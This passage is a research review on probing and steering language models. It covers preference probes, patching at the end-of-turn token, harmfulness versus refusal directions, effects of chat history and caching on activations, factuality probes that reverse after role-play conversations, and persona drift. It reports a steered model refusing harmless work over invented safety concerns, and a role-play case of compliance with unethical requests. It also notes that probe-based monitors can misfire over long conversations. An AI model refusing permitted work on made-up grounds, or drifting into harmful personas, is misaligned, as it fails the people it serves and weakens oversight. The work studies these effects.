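1. Present the limerick as Task A and the table as Task B, and record the choice. This is the recipient run.
2. Present the same tasks in the opposite order and save the state at the end-of-turn token. This is the donor run.
3. Repeat the recipient run, with the donor's state pasted in at the end-of-turn token.
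4. Check whether the model now chooses the other task.

Gilg and colleagues did this for every pair from a set of 100 tasks, in both orders, with five trials for each. When they pasted in the donor's state at all layers, the choice flipped in 56.9 percent of 9,611 orderings. They also pasted in the state at the line break after the end-of-turn token, but doing this alone showed no effect in a pilot.

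According to *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier write-up of the project, the prompt includes an instruction to begin the reply with "Task A:" or "Task B:". If the patching experiment used the same wording, the model produces "Task" from the final prompt token in either case, and its choice first appears in the letter that follows. The pasted state must then influence a response token through attention, either directly or through the other boundary tokens.

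Patching one layer at a time shows roughly when this happens. The flip rate was near zero up to layer 24, rose over the next three layers, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and fell to near zero at layer 35. A patch in the lower layers probably fails because the end-of-turn token is still collecting information from the recipient's own tasks, which overwrites the donor's choice. A patch at layer 35 fails because later tokens have already read the state.

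Gilg and colleagues conclude that later tokens could read the choice anywhere from layer 28 to layer 34, but their results allow a narrower conclusion. A patch at layer 34 flips more than half the choices, even though it leaves all reading in lower layers unchanged. A patch one layer higher flips almost none. For most of the flips at layer 34, the attention in a single layer near 34 or 35 must therefore be decisive. Later tokens may also read the choice in lower layers, but not enough to prevent a flip.

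Above layer 35, a probe at the end-of-turn token can still predict the model's preferences, but changing the state there no longer changes its choice.

### The slot and the task

The donor's state could contain the chosen task's position, its identity, or both. Gilg and colleagues tried to separate these with 200 source orderings, again patching all layers.

| What differs between donor and recipient | Choices that flip |
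|---|---|
| Only the order of the tasks | about 84% |
| The order, and the labels (Task 1 and Task 2 instead of Task A and Task B) | about 75% |
| Both tasks, which are unrelated to the donor's | about 31% |

The paper doesn't explain why the rate with the same tasks is 84 percent here and 56.9 percent in the full set. One possible reason is that the smaller set contains fewer pairs where the model picks the same slot in both orders. Copying the slot can't cause a flip for those pairs.

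The result with new labels shows that the state doesn't simply store the letter "B". A signal for "the second task" would transfer to a prompt that calls it Task 2. When the recipient contains two unrelated tasks, only the position of the donor's choice could carry over, so Gilg and colleagues attribute the 31 percent to a slot signal. They attribute the remaining 53 points to a task signal, which works only if the recipient contains the donor's preferred task. In their account, both signals lead to the same choice when the recipient contains the same tasks as the donor.

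But reversing the order makes the two signals disagree. The table shows the limerick example again.

| Run | Task A | Task B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, unaltered | limerick | temperatures | Task A |
| Donor | temperatures | limerick | Task B |
| Recipient that follows the donor's slot | limerick | temperatures | Task B |
| Recipient that follows the donor's task | limerick | temperatures | Task A |

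A flip means the model follows the slot and takes the task it turned down in both original runs. A signal for the limerick would keep the recipient on Task A and so prevent the flip. If the model picks the first slot in both orders, the two signals still point to different tasks. The 53-point difference shows that the flip depends on the prompt's content, but the difference can't come from a separate signal for the preferred task.

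The drop to 31 percent has other possible explanations. A state collected from two other tasks may fit the new prompt badly, so later tokens may rely more on the tasks themselves. The choice of recipients also limits how many can flip. If the model is equally likely to choose either slot for the new tasks, half the recipients already choose the donor's slot, and copying it can't flip them. A rate of 31 percent over all recipients would then be 62 percent of those that could flip.

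The patching experiment supports the claim that a choice between the two task slots is present at the end-of-turn token, but it doesn't test whether the preference probe's direction carries that choice. The probe learns a task's utility from prompts with only one task, so it can't represent which of two slots the model has chosen. The experiment also doesn't show that the model needs this token to choose. In the flips that failed, the other boundary tokens may have received the original choice directly from the tasks.

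### Steering the tasks' own tokens

Gilg and colleagues trained the probe at the end-of-turn token but tested its direction earlier in the prompt, adding it at every token of one task and subtracting it at every token of the other. They measured the strength c as a fraction of the average length of a state at that layer, so c = 0.05 adds a vector 5 percent as long as a typical state.

Across 20 layers tested on 50 pairs of tasks, the effect of steering rose sharply from layer 17, peaked at layer 23 and collapsed above layer 35. At layer 23, on a set of 150 pairs, steering the two tasks in opposite directions made the model almost always choose the task pushed up. Steering only one task changed the probability of choosing it by about 0.50 from one end of the steering range to the other.

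For pairs of harmless tasks, nearly all of this change came from pushing a task down. Pushing one up left the choice close to even. If the direction simply set the value of a task, pushing a task up should also change the choice. The negative end may instead mark a task as something to avoid, which is not quite the same as liking it less.

Steering works best at layers 17 to 26, below the layers where patching the end-of-turn token works (28 to 34). Gilg and colleagues suggest that the model evaluates the tasks at their own tokens, stores the resulting choice at the end-of-turn token, and reads it from there when it replies. This account is reasonable, but no single experiment connects the two results. One could test it by steering the tasks at layer 23 while holding the end-of-turn token at its unsteered state. If the choice no longer changed, the effect of steering would have to pass through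 that token.

An appendix on token positions complicates this account by claiming that steering has its largest effects at the turn boundary. It cites the main steering experiment, but other appendices to the same paper make clear that this experiment steers the tasks' own tokens, so the experiment provides no evidence for the claim.

The remark may come from the earlier write-up. In one experiment there, where the model rated single tasks instead of choosing between two, adding the direction at the marker that opens the assistant's turn changed the ratings in two of three answer formats. Adding it at the task tokens had no noticeable effect. The probe in that write-up came from layer 31. If the steering was at the same layer, it was above the best range of layers for task tokens but within the range where the end-of-turn state still affects the choice, so both sets of results could be right.

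The choice of layer could also explain why the earlier write-up found a much smaller effect on choices. In that write-up, steering the task tokens changed the probability of a choice by about 17 percentage points, while steering along a random direction changed it very little.

### The size of the push

A steering effect shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that it normally relies on that direction, especially if the added vector is larger than anything that occurs in an ordinary run.

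A value of 0.05 means a push of 5 percent of the state's length along one direction out of 5,376. A state typically extends only about 1.4 percent of its length along a random direction, so the push is between three and four times that. The probe's direction is not random, and states may vary more along it, so the relevant comparison is the distance along that direction between the tasks the model likes most and least. A push within that distance is better evidence of what happens in an ordinary run.

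Some steered replies suggest that steering can push the model outside an ordinary range of preferences. Gilg and colleagues also steered the model on open-ended prompts and asked it to rate its willingness to do a task from 1 to 10. It answered 0 at c = −0.05 and 12 at c = +0.05, both off the scale. It also turned down harmless work at both ends, citing invented safety concerns at the negative end and treating the work as beneath it at the positive end. This experiment differed from the one on choices between tasks, so it doesn't show that the steering in the choice experiment was too strong. Replies in the choice experiment became less coherent only beyond 0.06.

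A pasted state avoids part of this problem because it comes from an ordinary run. But pasting it can still create a conflict that no normal prompt would contain. The end-of-turn token contains a choice made for one order, while every other token belongs to a prompt with the opposite order.

### Removing the direction

Steering can't show that a direction is necessary, because the model might make the same choices without it. To test this, Gilg and colleagues removed the direction from the state at every token:

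h′ = h − (h · u) u

Here u is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, and h · u is how far the state extends along u. Even at layer 23, where steering works best, 98 to 99 percent of choices stayed the same. Gilg and colleagues counted the model's most common choice over three runs.

Removing the random directions changed more choices than removing the probe's, but the removals may have differed in size. Each takes out one dimension, and the amount removed along it is h · u, which can differ greatly between directions. If states extend further along the random directions than along the probe's, removing a random direction changes them more. Gilg and colleagues kept the length of u the same in both cases, which doesn't equalise h · u. A fairer control would match the size of the change.

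The size of the change could also explain why adding the direction has a much larger effect than removing it. Steering adds a fixed and fairly large amount, while removal takes out only what is already there. A model could use the direction slightly in ordinary choices and still respond strongly when a large amount is added.

The model may also have other directions it can use. Gilg and colleagues removed the probe's direction from saved states, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this several times. Each new probe predicted preferences on training topics almost as well as the original, but accuracy on topics left out of training fell sharply after the first removal. Only the original direction generalises across topics, yet the model can evidently choose between tasks without it. Removing many related directions at once would better test whether the model needs any of this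 information.

### The negative result on Qwen

An accurate preference probe barely steered Qwen-3.5-122B in a test of six layers and ten pairs of tasks. Steering toward one task in a pair at c = 0.05 changed the probability of choosing it by between −0.05 and +0.06. With so few pairs, none of these changes is clearly different from zero.

The choice of layers may matter more than the number of pairs. On Gemma, steering works best between 27 and 42 percent of the way through the network. The six layers tested on Qwen were at 25, 50, 58, 69, 79 and 90 percent of its depth, so none was in that range. If Qwen evaluates tasks at a similar relative depth, the test missed the most promising layers.

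Gilg and colleagues also increased c at layer 38, where the probe was most accurate, to as high as 2.0, which adds a vector twice as long as the state. The change in probability stayed between 0.05 and 0.17, without a steady trend. But layer 38 is at 79 percent of Qwen's depth, which corresponds to about layer 49 on Gemma, where steering doesn't work either. Stronger steering at this layer therefore provides little evidence about whether Qwen uses the direction elsewhere.

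The result confirms that the layer with the most accurate probe can be a bad place to steer. It is weaker evidence of a difference between the two models, though Qwen's routing may well contribute. The failure isn't common to all Qwen models. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a forum post, reports that a vector captured at the end of the user's prompt substantially changes the behaviour of Qwen3.6-27B. That vector concerns how the model's answers will be graded, so the different outcome could also be due to the property being steered.

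### Asking whether a request could cause harm

Zhao and colleagues also used steering to test whether their harmfulness and refusal directions have different meanings. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make a model refuse it. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals up to 94 percent of the time and the refusal direction up to 100 percent. Refusals alone therefore don't show whether the model now treats the request as harmful or is only more inclined to refuse.

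To separate judging a request harmful from being inclined to refuse it, the researchers changed the question the model had to answer. Each prompt stated what a user wanted to do, then asked whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A model that treats the request as harmful should therefore say "Certainly", while one that is merely inclined to refuse should say "No".

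| Vector added to a harmless request | Effect on an ordinary request | Answer to the harm question |
|---|---|---|
| None | the model helps | "No" |
| Harmfulness direction | the model often refuses | shifts to "Certainly" |
| Refusal direction | the model refuses | mostly stays "No" |

Zhao and colleagues show this pattern on Qwen2 and report similar results for the other models and for other wordings of the question. The harmfulness direction leads to a refusal in one setting and to "Certainly", a typical opening for a helpful reply, in the other, so it can't simply be making certain words more likely. A change in how the model judges the request explains both results.

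The evidence for the refusal direction is less direct. The unsteered model already says "No" to the harm question, so a vector with no effect would give the same result. The refusal direction does cause refusals on ordinary requests and affects the answers in other versions of the test, but an unchanged "No" does not establish that the model's judgement of the request is unchanged. The vector could slightly raise the model's estimate of harm while also making "No" more likely, which could hide the change in judgement.

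"Harmfulness" may also be too specific a name for the direction, which includes anything else that separates the harmful instructions from the harmless ones, such as alarming vocabulary. Adding a signal for alarming words to a harmless request could also lead the model to answer that the request might cause harm. Comparing requests with the same alarming words but different intentions would help to separate harmfulness from vocabulary.

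Zhao and colleagues added each vector to all the tokens of the instruction, even though they had taken the refusal direction from the final prompt token. The opposite answers therefore show that the two directions affect the model differently, but not that the model uses harmfulness at the last content token or refusal at the final prompt token. Testing that would require adding each vector only at the token it came from.

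## How earlier turns enter the reading at a new turn

Most of the probes and interventions described so far used prompts with a single user message. In a longer chat, the prompt also contains everything the user and the model wrote earlier, and the model has no other memory of the conversation. *SwiftCache* (2026), a paper on running chat models efficiently, describes a multi-turn chat as a series of independent requests. For each request, the software runs the model on the earlier text followed by the user's new message.

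### Old states and new tokens

Suppose a user writes "Name a fruit." to Gemma 3 and gets the reply "Apple." The user then writes "Name another.", gets "Pear.", and asks "Which is sweeter?" If each word and punctuation mark counts as one token, the three prompts are 13, 28 and 44 tokens long.

| Turn | Prompt length | Tokens already in the key-value cache | Tokens the model computes in the prompt pass | Final prompt token |
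|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | none | Nos. 1–13 | No. 13 |
| 2 | 28 | Nos. 1–15 | Nos. 16–28 | No. 28 |
| 3 | 44 | Nos. 1–30 | Nos. 31–44 | No. 44 |

The reply "Apple." takes up Nos. 14 and 15. The model then generates the end-of-turn token (No. 16) and stops. It runs that token through its layers only in the next prompt pass, along with the user's new message and the template tokens around it.

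In the third prompt, the three line breaks just before replies are Nos. 13, 28 and 44. Later tokens can't alter earlier states, so No. 13 still has the state from which the model produced "Apple". When No. 44 attends to "Apple", the model computes a new query but uses the key and value it computed in the first turn.

The keys and values computed for earlier messages stay the same at later turns. New tokens attend to them with different queries and combine them differently, so the state at No. 44 can represent the first message differently from the state at No. 13 without the model re-encoding that message.

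The cache saves time by reusing stored keys and values for an identical beginning, and *Intent-Aware Caching for Efficient LLM Serving* (2026) points out that this leaves the model's output unchanged. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, keeps the keys and values in blocks after a request ends and discards blocks when memory runs short. It then has to recompute the missing part, as *PATTON* (2026) explains. The same tokens in the same order give the same states, apart from rounding, so one run over the finished conversation gives the readings at all three turn boundaries.

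Caching also doesn't help a model find information in a long history. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) notes that caching doesn't change how a model distributes its attention, so a model that attends too little to the middle of a conversation will still do so.

In models with windowed or recurrent layers, such as Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, only the full-attention layers give a new turn direct access to all earlier turns.

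### When the history itself changes

The old states stay the same only if the text before them is unchanged. An edit changes the context or position of every token after it, so the stored keys and values for those tokens no longer match, even where the tokens themselves are the same (*Callo*, 2026). If the edit is at the start, the software has to recompute the whole prompt (*Don't Break the Cache*, 2026).

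| What happens to the history | What happens to the earlier states |
|---|---|
| The user adds a message at the end | all stay the same |
| The server discards cached blocks and recomputes them | all stay the same, apart from rounding |
| The template removes old reasoning | those after the removed reasoning change |
| The software drops the oldest turns | those after the cut change |
| A summary replaces the early turns | those of the early turns disappear, and later ones change |
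| The server permanently discards selected tokens' keys and values | later tokens can no longer attend to those tokens |

Some chat templates remove a model's written reasoning from earlier turns. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) mentions templates that rewrite earlier tokens as a case where the software must recompute everything after the change. If the model in the example had written 50 tokens of reasoning before "Apple," that word would have been token 64. In the second prompt, without the reasoning, it becomes token 14, and its new state can't contain anything from those 50 tokens. The reasoning can still affect the second turn through the answer it led to. But if the model rejected "Banana" and didn't include the reason in its answer, it has no access to that reason in the second turn.

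This loss can reduce accuracy. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on the multi-turn part of BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt improved accuracy by about 2 to 5 percent.

Truncating a conversation changes the activations at later messages. For example, a user might ask for a fruit and then write "Name another." If the software drops the first exchange to save space, the tokens of the second message stay the same, but the model computes their activations without the context that gave "another" its meaning.

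A third approach replaces old turns with a summary. *MT-OSC* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to condense four exchanges at a time into one shorter exchange. At the sixth turn, the prompt contains the condensed exchange, the fifth exchange word for word, and the new message. The model's activations on the fifth exchange change because the text before it has changed.

This method removed up to 72 percent of the history's tokens in ten-turn chats. On maths problems whose details arrived over several messages, the average history shrank from 1,260 to 354 tokens, while accuracy rose from 83.5 to 84.8 percent. On a test of recalling earlier content, accuracy fell from 94.2 to 92.2 percent. Across all the datasets, the change in performance was not statistically significant. A model can evidently perform about as well with very different internal states, so similar answers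 don't show that a probe will give similar readings.

Cache compression is hard to notice because it leaves the transcript intact. *KV Cache Optimization Strategies for Scalable and Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) warns that some methods permanently discard the keys and values of tokens that later turns may need. If the deployed model used such a method, a researcher who replays the full transcript without compression will record activations that the model never had.

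### The same history in two formats

Even if the software keeps every word of the history, it can present it in different ways, and Liu and colleagues compared two. The native format uses the model's own chat template, with separate user and assistant turns. The other, used in some earlier studies, puts the whole dialogue into one user message and marks the speakers with plain-text labels.

Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B scored about 6 to 8 percent higher on multi-turn BFCL with the native format. Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds. In a separate test, changing only the seed moved multi-turn scores by up to about 3 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

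The single-message format has only one turn boundary, because the earlier replies become part of the user's text and lose the template tokens around them. Minder and colleagues found that much of the effect of chat training passes through template tokens, which may be why removing most of them hurts. Liu and colleagues did not examine activations, so they can't confirm this. Still, when a researcher pastes a transcript into one user message, the state at the final prompt token may differ from the one the model would have in a real chat.

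### What the last message leaves out

A new message often makes little sense without the earlier ones. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants a light travel laptop, then adds a $900 budget and Linux support, and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" The last message doesn't mention the laptop or the budget.

Tannenbaum analysed the user's side of 670 commercial conversations and 7,463 from PRISM, a public dataset. In the median conversation, the final message contained only about 36 percent of the distinct content words the user had written. This is mostly because one message is short compared with the whole conversation. A random sample of the user's words, as long as the final message, would have contained almost as many distinct ones.

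A count of explicit requirements and other cues, such as a budget, a location, a correction or a request for evidence, is more informative. In 50.3 percent of the commercial conversations and 44.8 percent of those in PRISM, at least one kind of cue appeared earlier but not in the final message. In conversations with five or more user messages, the figures were 72.2 and 71.0 percent. The final message also introduced a new kind of cue in nearly a fifth of conversations, so it often adds to the request rather than summarizing it.

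These counts of words in transcripts show how often a state at the new turn boundary needs information from earlier turns to represent the full request. They don't show whether the models used the earlier details.

Information from a user's message may reach a new turn indirectly, through an earlier reply. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) describes an airline agent that promises a full refund from the customer's travel insurance. The promise is based on an earlier reply, in which the agent combined the customer's health problem with an insurance record from a tool and decided that the customer was eligible.

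Tang and colleagues traced such claims back through 685 conversations. A single attribution step, which looks for the turns that most influenced a claim, recovered 11 to 38 percent of the original sources. Repeating the step on each intermediate reply recovered 82 to 94 percent. Some of this gap comes from the design, since a single step keeps at most three turns by default and the sources may be many steps away. Language models produced the reference answers, although the researchers checked a sample.

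Still, the model can draw on an earlier reply instead of the material behind it. If the agent had misread the insurance record, the history would contain both the record and the mistaken conclusion. Later tokens could attend to either, and a probe at the new boundary might detect the mistaken conclusion even though the correct record is still in the cache.

### Readings that come and go

Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vector readings on Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the current passage or the one about to follow. Earlier context also affects the readings. In the two messages about a marriage, changing one earlier word changed the readings for an identical description of a party. But the researchers found no sign that the model continuously tracks each person's emotions.

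One test used 16 scenarios in which one person feels one emotion and a second person another, followed by a statement that mentions both people again. At the emotion words, the matching vectors responded in early layers and stayed high. When the text later referred to one of the people, such as with "her", the vector for that person's emotion was weak in early layers but rose in later ones, while the vector for the other person's emotion stayed low.

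One would expect this if the model leaves the emotion in the states of earlier tokens and retrieves it through attention when it becomes relevant. If a user mentions an anxious sister in the first turn and asks about train times in the third, the sister's anxiety may not show up at the third turn boundary, but it may return if the user later asks what to write to her. A low reading at the third turn would therefore not show that the model had lost the information.

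The researchers also searched directly for a lasting emotional state. They collected dialogues that began with a description of a character's emotion. In some, the character expressed that emotion. In others, the character hid it, wrote a story or talked about something unrelated. They trained a probe on the model's activations during the character's own turns to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. Random guessing would be right 6.7 percent of the time.

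On held-out dialogues, the probe was right 71 percent of the time when the character expressed the emotion and 76 percent when the character hid it. When the conversation was about a neutral topic, accuracy fell to 39 percent, which was far above guessing. But on a large collection of ordinary documents, the probe's responses were weak, and the passages with the strongest responses had little emotional content.

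Sofroniew and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned quirks of its training dialogues. They suggest that any lasting state is nonlinear or exists only implicitly in the keys and values. A linear probe would miss a nonlinear state, so the search can't rule one out, but it does make a simple "this user is sad" direction, active at every token, less likely.

Another experiment is relevant to the turn boundary, where the speaker changes. The researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different emotions. For each speaker's turns, they computed separate vectors for the human's emotions and the assistant's emotions. The vectors for the current speaker's emotions were nearly the same whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and so were the vectors for the other speaker's emotions. But the current speaker's vectors were almost at right angles to the other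 speaker's.

The model seems to represent a user's sadness along one direction while the user is writing and along another while the assistant is writing. A probe trained on the user's own words could miss the sadness after the speaker changes, even if the activations still encode it. Sofroniew and colleagues computed these directions over whole turns, so it is unclear at which boundary token the model switches from one to the other.

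### When the probe's answer reverses

A direction that still responds but now points to the wrong answer is a more serious problem. Lampinen, Li and colleagues found this with a probe for factual answers on Gemma 3 27B in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026).

The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once followed by "No". They recorded the model's state at the answer token and trained a logistic regression to predict whether the answer was correct. The training questions were general, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They trained on 90 percent of them, held out the rest for testing, and balanced the sets so that "Yes" and "No" were correct equally often.

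To measure how well the probe separates right from wrong answers, they computed a margin:

margin = Σ [φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁺) − φ(qᵢ, aᵢ⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability, qᵢ is a question, aᵢ⁺ is the correct answer and aᵢ⁻ is the incorrect one. A question adds 5 to the margin if its correct answer scores 2 and its incorrect one −3, and subtracts 3 if the scores are −1 and 2. A negative total means the probe mostly rates the incorrect answers as more factual.

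Lampinen and colleagues first tried a short conversation in which the user declares it "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers. After a few exchanges, the probe's margin for general questions became negative. A similar probe for ethical questions also reversed. They concluded that these probes might be detecting the answer that is appropriate in the conversation, which is normally the true one.

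They therefore added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, labelled according to the real facts. A probe could then do well only by finding a direction that separated true from false answers whether or not the user had asked for reversed ones. They used the probe trained on this larger set in the remaining experiments.

The main test used two conversations written in advance. One was with a different model, about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written the replies in either conversation, but the researchers inserted them into its history as if it had.

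After both conversations, the margin for general questions was roughly the same as before, but it became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" The model's own answers changed in much the same way. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Questions | No earlier conversation | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
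|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | not tested | 0 |

The chakras result is easier to interpret, because people disagree about how to correctly answer questions about a model's consciousness. The table also shows that the change can extend somewhat beyond the topic. After the chakras conversation, Gemma gave fewer correct answers to questions about what kind of system it is, which makes sense if it had just called itself a god.

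The researchers got a similar result when they repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma write its own replies, so the reversal doesn't depend on using another model's words. In an invented argument between two copies of a model about whether they are conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing, so the reversal doesn't depend on a slow build-up either.

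Stories changed the readings much less than the conversations did. The readings hardly changed when Gemma's history included a science-fiction story, written at the user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model changed them somewhat more. The topic alone therefore can't explain the reversal. Lampinen and colleagues interpret it as the model playing a role that the conversation suggests, not as a change in what the model knows.

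A further exchange at the end of the chakras conversation supports this interpretation. The user said that the model was under evaluation and asked it to report any problems with its replies, and the model criticised them. The margin for the chakras questions then shifted substantially back towards the correct answers, but it did not rise above chance. The states of all the earlier tokens were unchanged, so adding one exchange was enough to change how the model represented the next question.

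The effect was weaker in Gemma 3 12B and hardly present in the 4B model. On Qwen3 14B, the researchers could reproduce only the opposite-day result, because the model answered the consciousness questions no better than chance even without a conversation.

All these readings come from the answer token, which the model processes after the turn boundary, so extending the result to the final prompt token is an inference. Part of it follows from the architecture. The final prompt token's top-layer state determines whether "Yes" or "No" is more likely, so that state must have changed if the model's answers reverse. This doesn't show that a direction for truth has reversed there. A probe trained to detect the true answer could be wrong even though one trained to predict the model's answer might still be right.

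Lampinen and colleagues ran one experiment at the token just before the answer. They found a direction there that predicts a "Yes", again training on general questions with and without the opposite-day prompt. With no earlier conversation, adding this direction made the model more likely to say "Yes". After the chakras conversation, adding it made the model more likely to say "No" to the chakras questions. After the consciousness conversation, it worked as expected. The history can therefore reverse the effect of a change made at the turn boundary, but it doesn't always.

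### Personas and assumptions about the user

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model stays to its usual assistant persona, which can help show whether any role it takes on in a conversation lasts. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play up to 275 characters, averaged the states over the response tokens, and subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the default assistant. A reply that scores high along the resulting direction resembles the assistant's usual replies.

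Three other language models played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The scores stayed within the assistant's usual range throughout coding and writing conversations, but fell well below it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

To find out what drives these scores, Lu and colleagues turned each user message into a vector with a separate text encoder and used it to predict the score of the next reply. The vector explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in that score, but only 10 percent of the variation in how much the score changed from the previous reply. They conclude that the persona depends mostly on the latest message and less on its previous position.

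The evidence for this is weaker than it appears from the numbers. A message can reveal that it comes from a therapy conversation, and replies in those conversations score lower on average. The researchers acknowledge that the user's later messages also respond to the model's earlier replies. To separate the effect of the latest message from that of the history, one would have to put the same message after different conversations and compare the replies.

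One of their case studies comes closer to such a comparison. The user first told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and the score dropped as the model complied with unethical requests. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the score gradually returned to the usual range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the runs, although it had complied consistently before. The original instruction was still in the context, but it had less influence.

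Earlier turns mattered more in another experiment. Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and other models a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the second turn. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often the second reply was harmful (r between 0.39 and 0.52 across the models). But the role instruction was still in the prompt, so the models could have used it directly instead of carrying the persona over from the first reply.

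Assumptions about the user may be more persistent. In one chat, Gemma 2 9B was given four programming questions of increasing sophistication and asked after each to classify the user. It answered "novice" every time. This is weak evidence because it comes from one short series of questions, and if the model's earlier answers stayed in the conversation, it may just have been staying consistent with them. A probe trained on single messages, however, classified the user as an expert with full confidence when a beginner's opening message was followed by a more advanced one.

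The probe's reading could be right about the latest message, which did look like an expert's, while the model's answer may have drawn on the whole conversation. A probe trained only on single messages could not have learned to distinguish what the latest message suggests about the user from what the whole conversation suggests.

### Using a single-turn probe in a conversation

In single-turn training data, the last message is the entire conversation, so a probe can perform well by detecting properties of that message, even if the researcher wants it to detect properties of the conversation. In a longer conversation, a user might ask "How much would I need?" after a question about baking bread or after one about poisoning someone. The message is the same in both cases, but a probe for harmful requests should give the second a much higher score.

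Pairs of conversations that have different earlier turns but the same last message and template tokens can also test whether a probe's score depends on the history. Any difference in score must come from the earlier turns. If the scores are the same, the activations at the token being read may not contain information about the history, or they may contain it in a direction the probe doesn't use. Training a new probe on such pairs would help distinguish these two cases.

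Good results on unrelated questions don't show that a probe will work on the subject of the conversation. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, the reversal barely showed in results on general questions. Adding opposite-day conversations to the training data didn't prevent it, so a probe that works after one kind of history may still fail after another.

A conversation can also move all the scores in the same direction. After the consciousness conversation, the factuality probe gave both correct and incorrect answers somewhat lower scores. Such a shift doesn't affect the margin, which compares the two answers, but it can set off a monitor that raises an alarm below a fixed score. That monitor would need a new threshold for long conversations even if the probe still ranked the answers correctly.

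The researcher also has to decide whether the label applies to the latest message or to the whole chat. If a user asks for something harmful, gets a refusal and then asks about the weather, a low score at the second boundary is correct for the latest message. A monitor can keep the score from the first boundary, so it can detect the earlier request even if the newest state doesn't encode it.

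## Reading at the boundary compared with reading inside the response

A researcher can also read the states from the model's reply once part of it has been written. Response tokens can attend to the whole prompt and the reply so far, so their states can draw on more information, but it is harder to tell what a probe has detected in them.

The final prompt token has only one state for a given conversation, while each sampled reply has its own series of states. Suppose a model refuses a borderline request in seven samples out of ten. A probe at the final prompt token receives the same state and makes the same prediction every time, so it can be right about at most seven of the ten replies. A probe a few words into the reply can be right about all ten, but by then the text itself may reveal the refusal with words like "I'm sorry". Kazei avoids the limit at the final prompt token by having the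 model always take its most likely token, so each prompt has exactly one reply.

A single word can change the rest of a reply. Kazei took 30 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and forced the reply to begin with "As", a common opening of the model's refusals. The model then refused 37 percent of them, although the prompt and the state at the final prompt token had not changed. Steering the state towards refusal gave a similar rate, 30 percent. A state from later in such a reply partly reflects the word "As", whatever information the model had about the answer.

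A text baseline for a response probe therefore needs both the prompt and the reply up to the probed token. A baseline given only the prompt would make the probe look better than it is.

### Averages over the reply

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared how well prompt tokens and response tokens represent the content of a caption. They gave Qwen3-14B 1,024 captions of Wikipedia images without the images, told it to imagine what each scene would look like, and recorded the states of the first 128 tokens it generated. DINOv2, a separate vision model, turned each image into a vector. If Qwen3-14B's states represent the captions well, two captions should have similar states when their images have similar vectors.

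The measure starts from two tables of similarities:

K(i, j) = uᵢ · uⱼ and L(i, j) = vᵢ · vⱼ

Here uᵢ is the language model's vector for caption i, and vᵢ is the vision model's vector for the matching image. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares the two tables:

CKA = Σ K′(i, j) L′(i, j) / √(Σ K′(i, j)² · Σ L′(i, j)²)

The sums run over all pairs of different captions. K′ and L′ are the tables after centring, which removes the part of a similarity that comes from a caption resembling all the others. The alignment is high if, for example, two captions of power stations have similar states, a caption of a cat has a different state, and the images follow the same pattern. Two unrelated sets of vectors score about 0, and identical patterns score 1. Wang and colleagues use a corrected version of CKA because the usual one can give unrelated vectors a high score when there are many dimensions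 and few samples.

| States from the top layer | Alignment with the images |
|---|---|
| Average over the generated tokens | 0.410 |
| Largest value in each dimension over the generated tokens | 0.351 |
| Attention-weighted average over the generated tokens | 0.293 |
| Best single generated token | 0.291 |
| Average over the prompt tokens | 0.184 |

The average over prompt tokens did only about as well as the best single tokens near the prompt's end, probably because early tokens can't attend to the rest of the caption, so they dilute the average.

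The best single generated token beat the prompt average by 0.107, and averaging over the reply added another 0.119, so reading later and combining tokens each account for roughly half of the advantage. This comparison favours single tokens, because Wang and colleagues picked the best one by its alignment with the images. An arbitrary response token can do much worse than the prompt. In another test, they found each caption's ten nearest neighbours in the language model and counted how many were also among the ten nearest images. The overlap was 12.1 percent for the average over the reply, 6.2 percent for the caption's last token and 2.9 percent for the last generated token. The last generated token, which is "Now" in the example they print, has no special role because the software cut off every reply after 128 tokens.

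The gap between 0.410 and 0.184 probably overstates how much better response states are in general. The main results come from the top layer, but prompt tokens did best at middle layers. The model was also in thinking mode, so the top-layer state at the final prompt token has to predict the same opening reasoning tag for all 1,024 captions.

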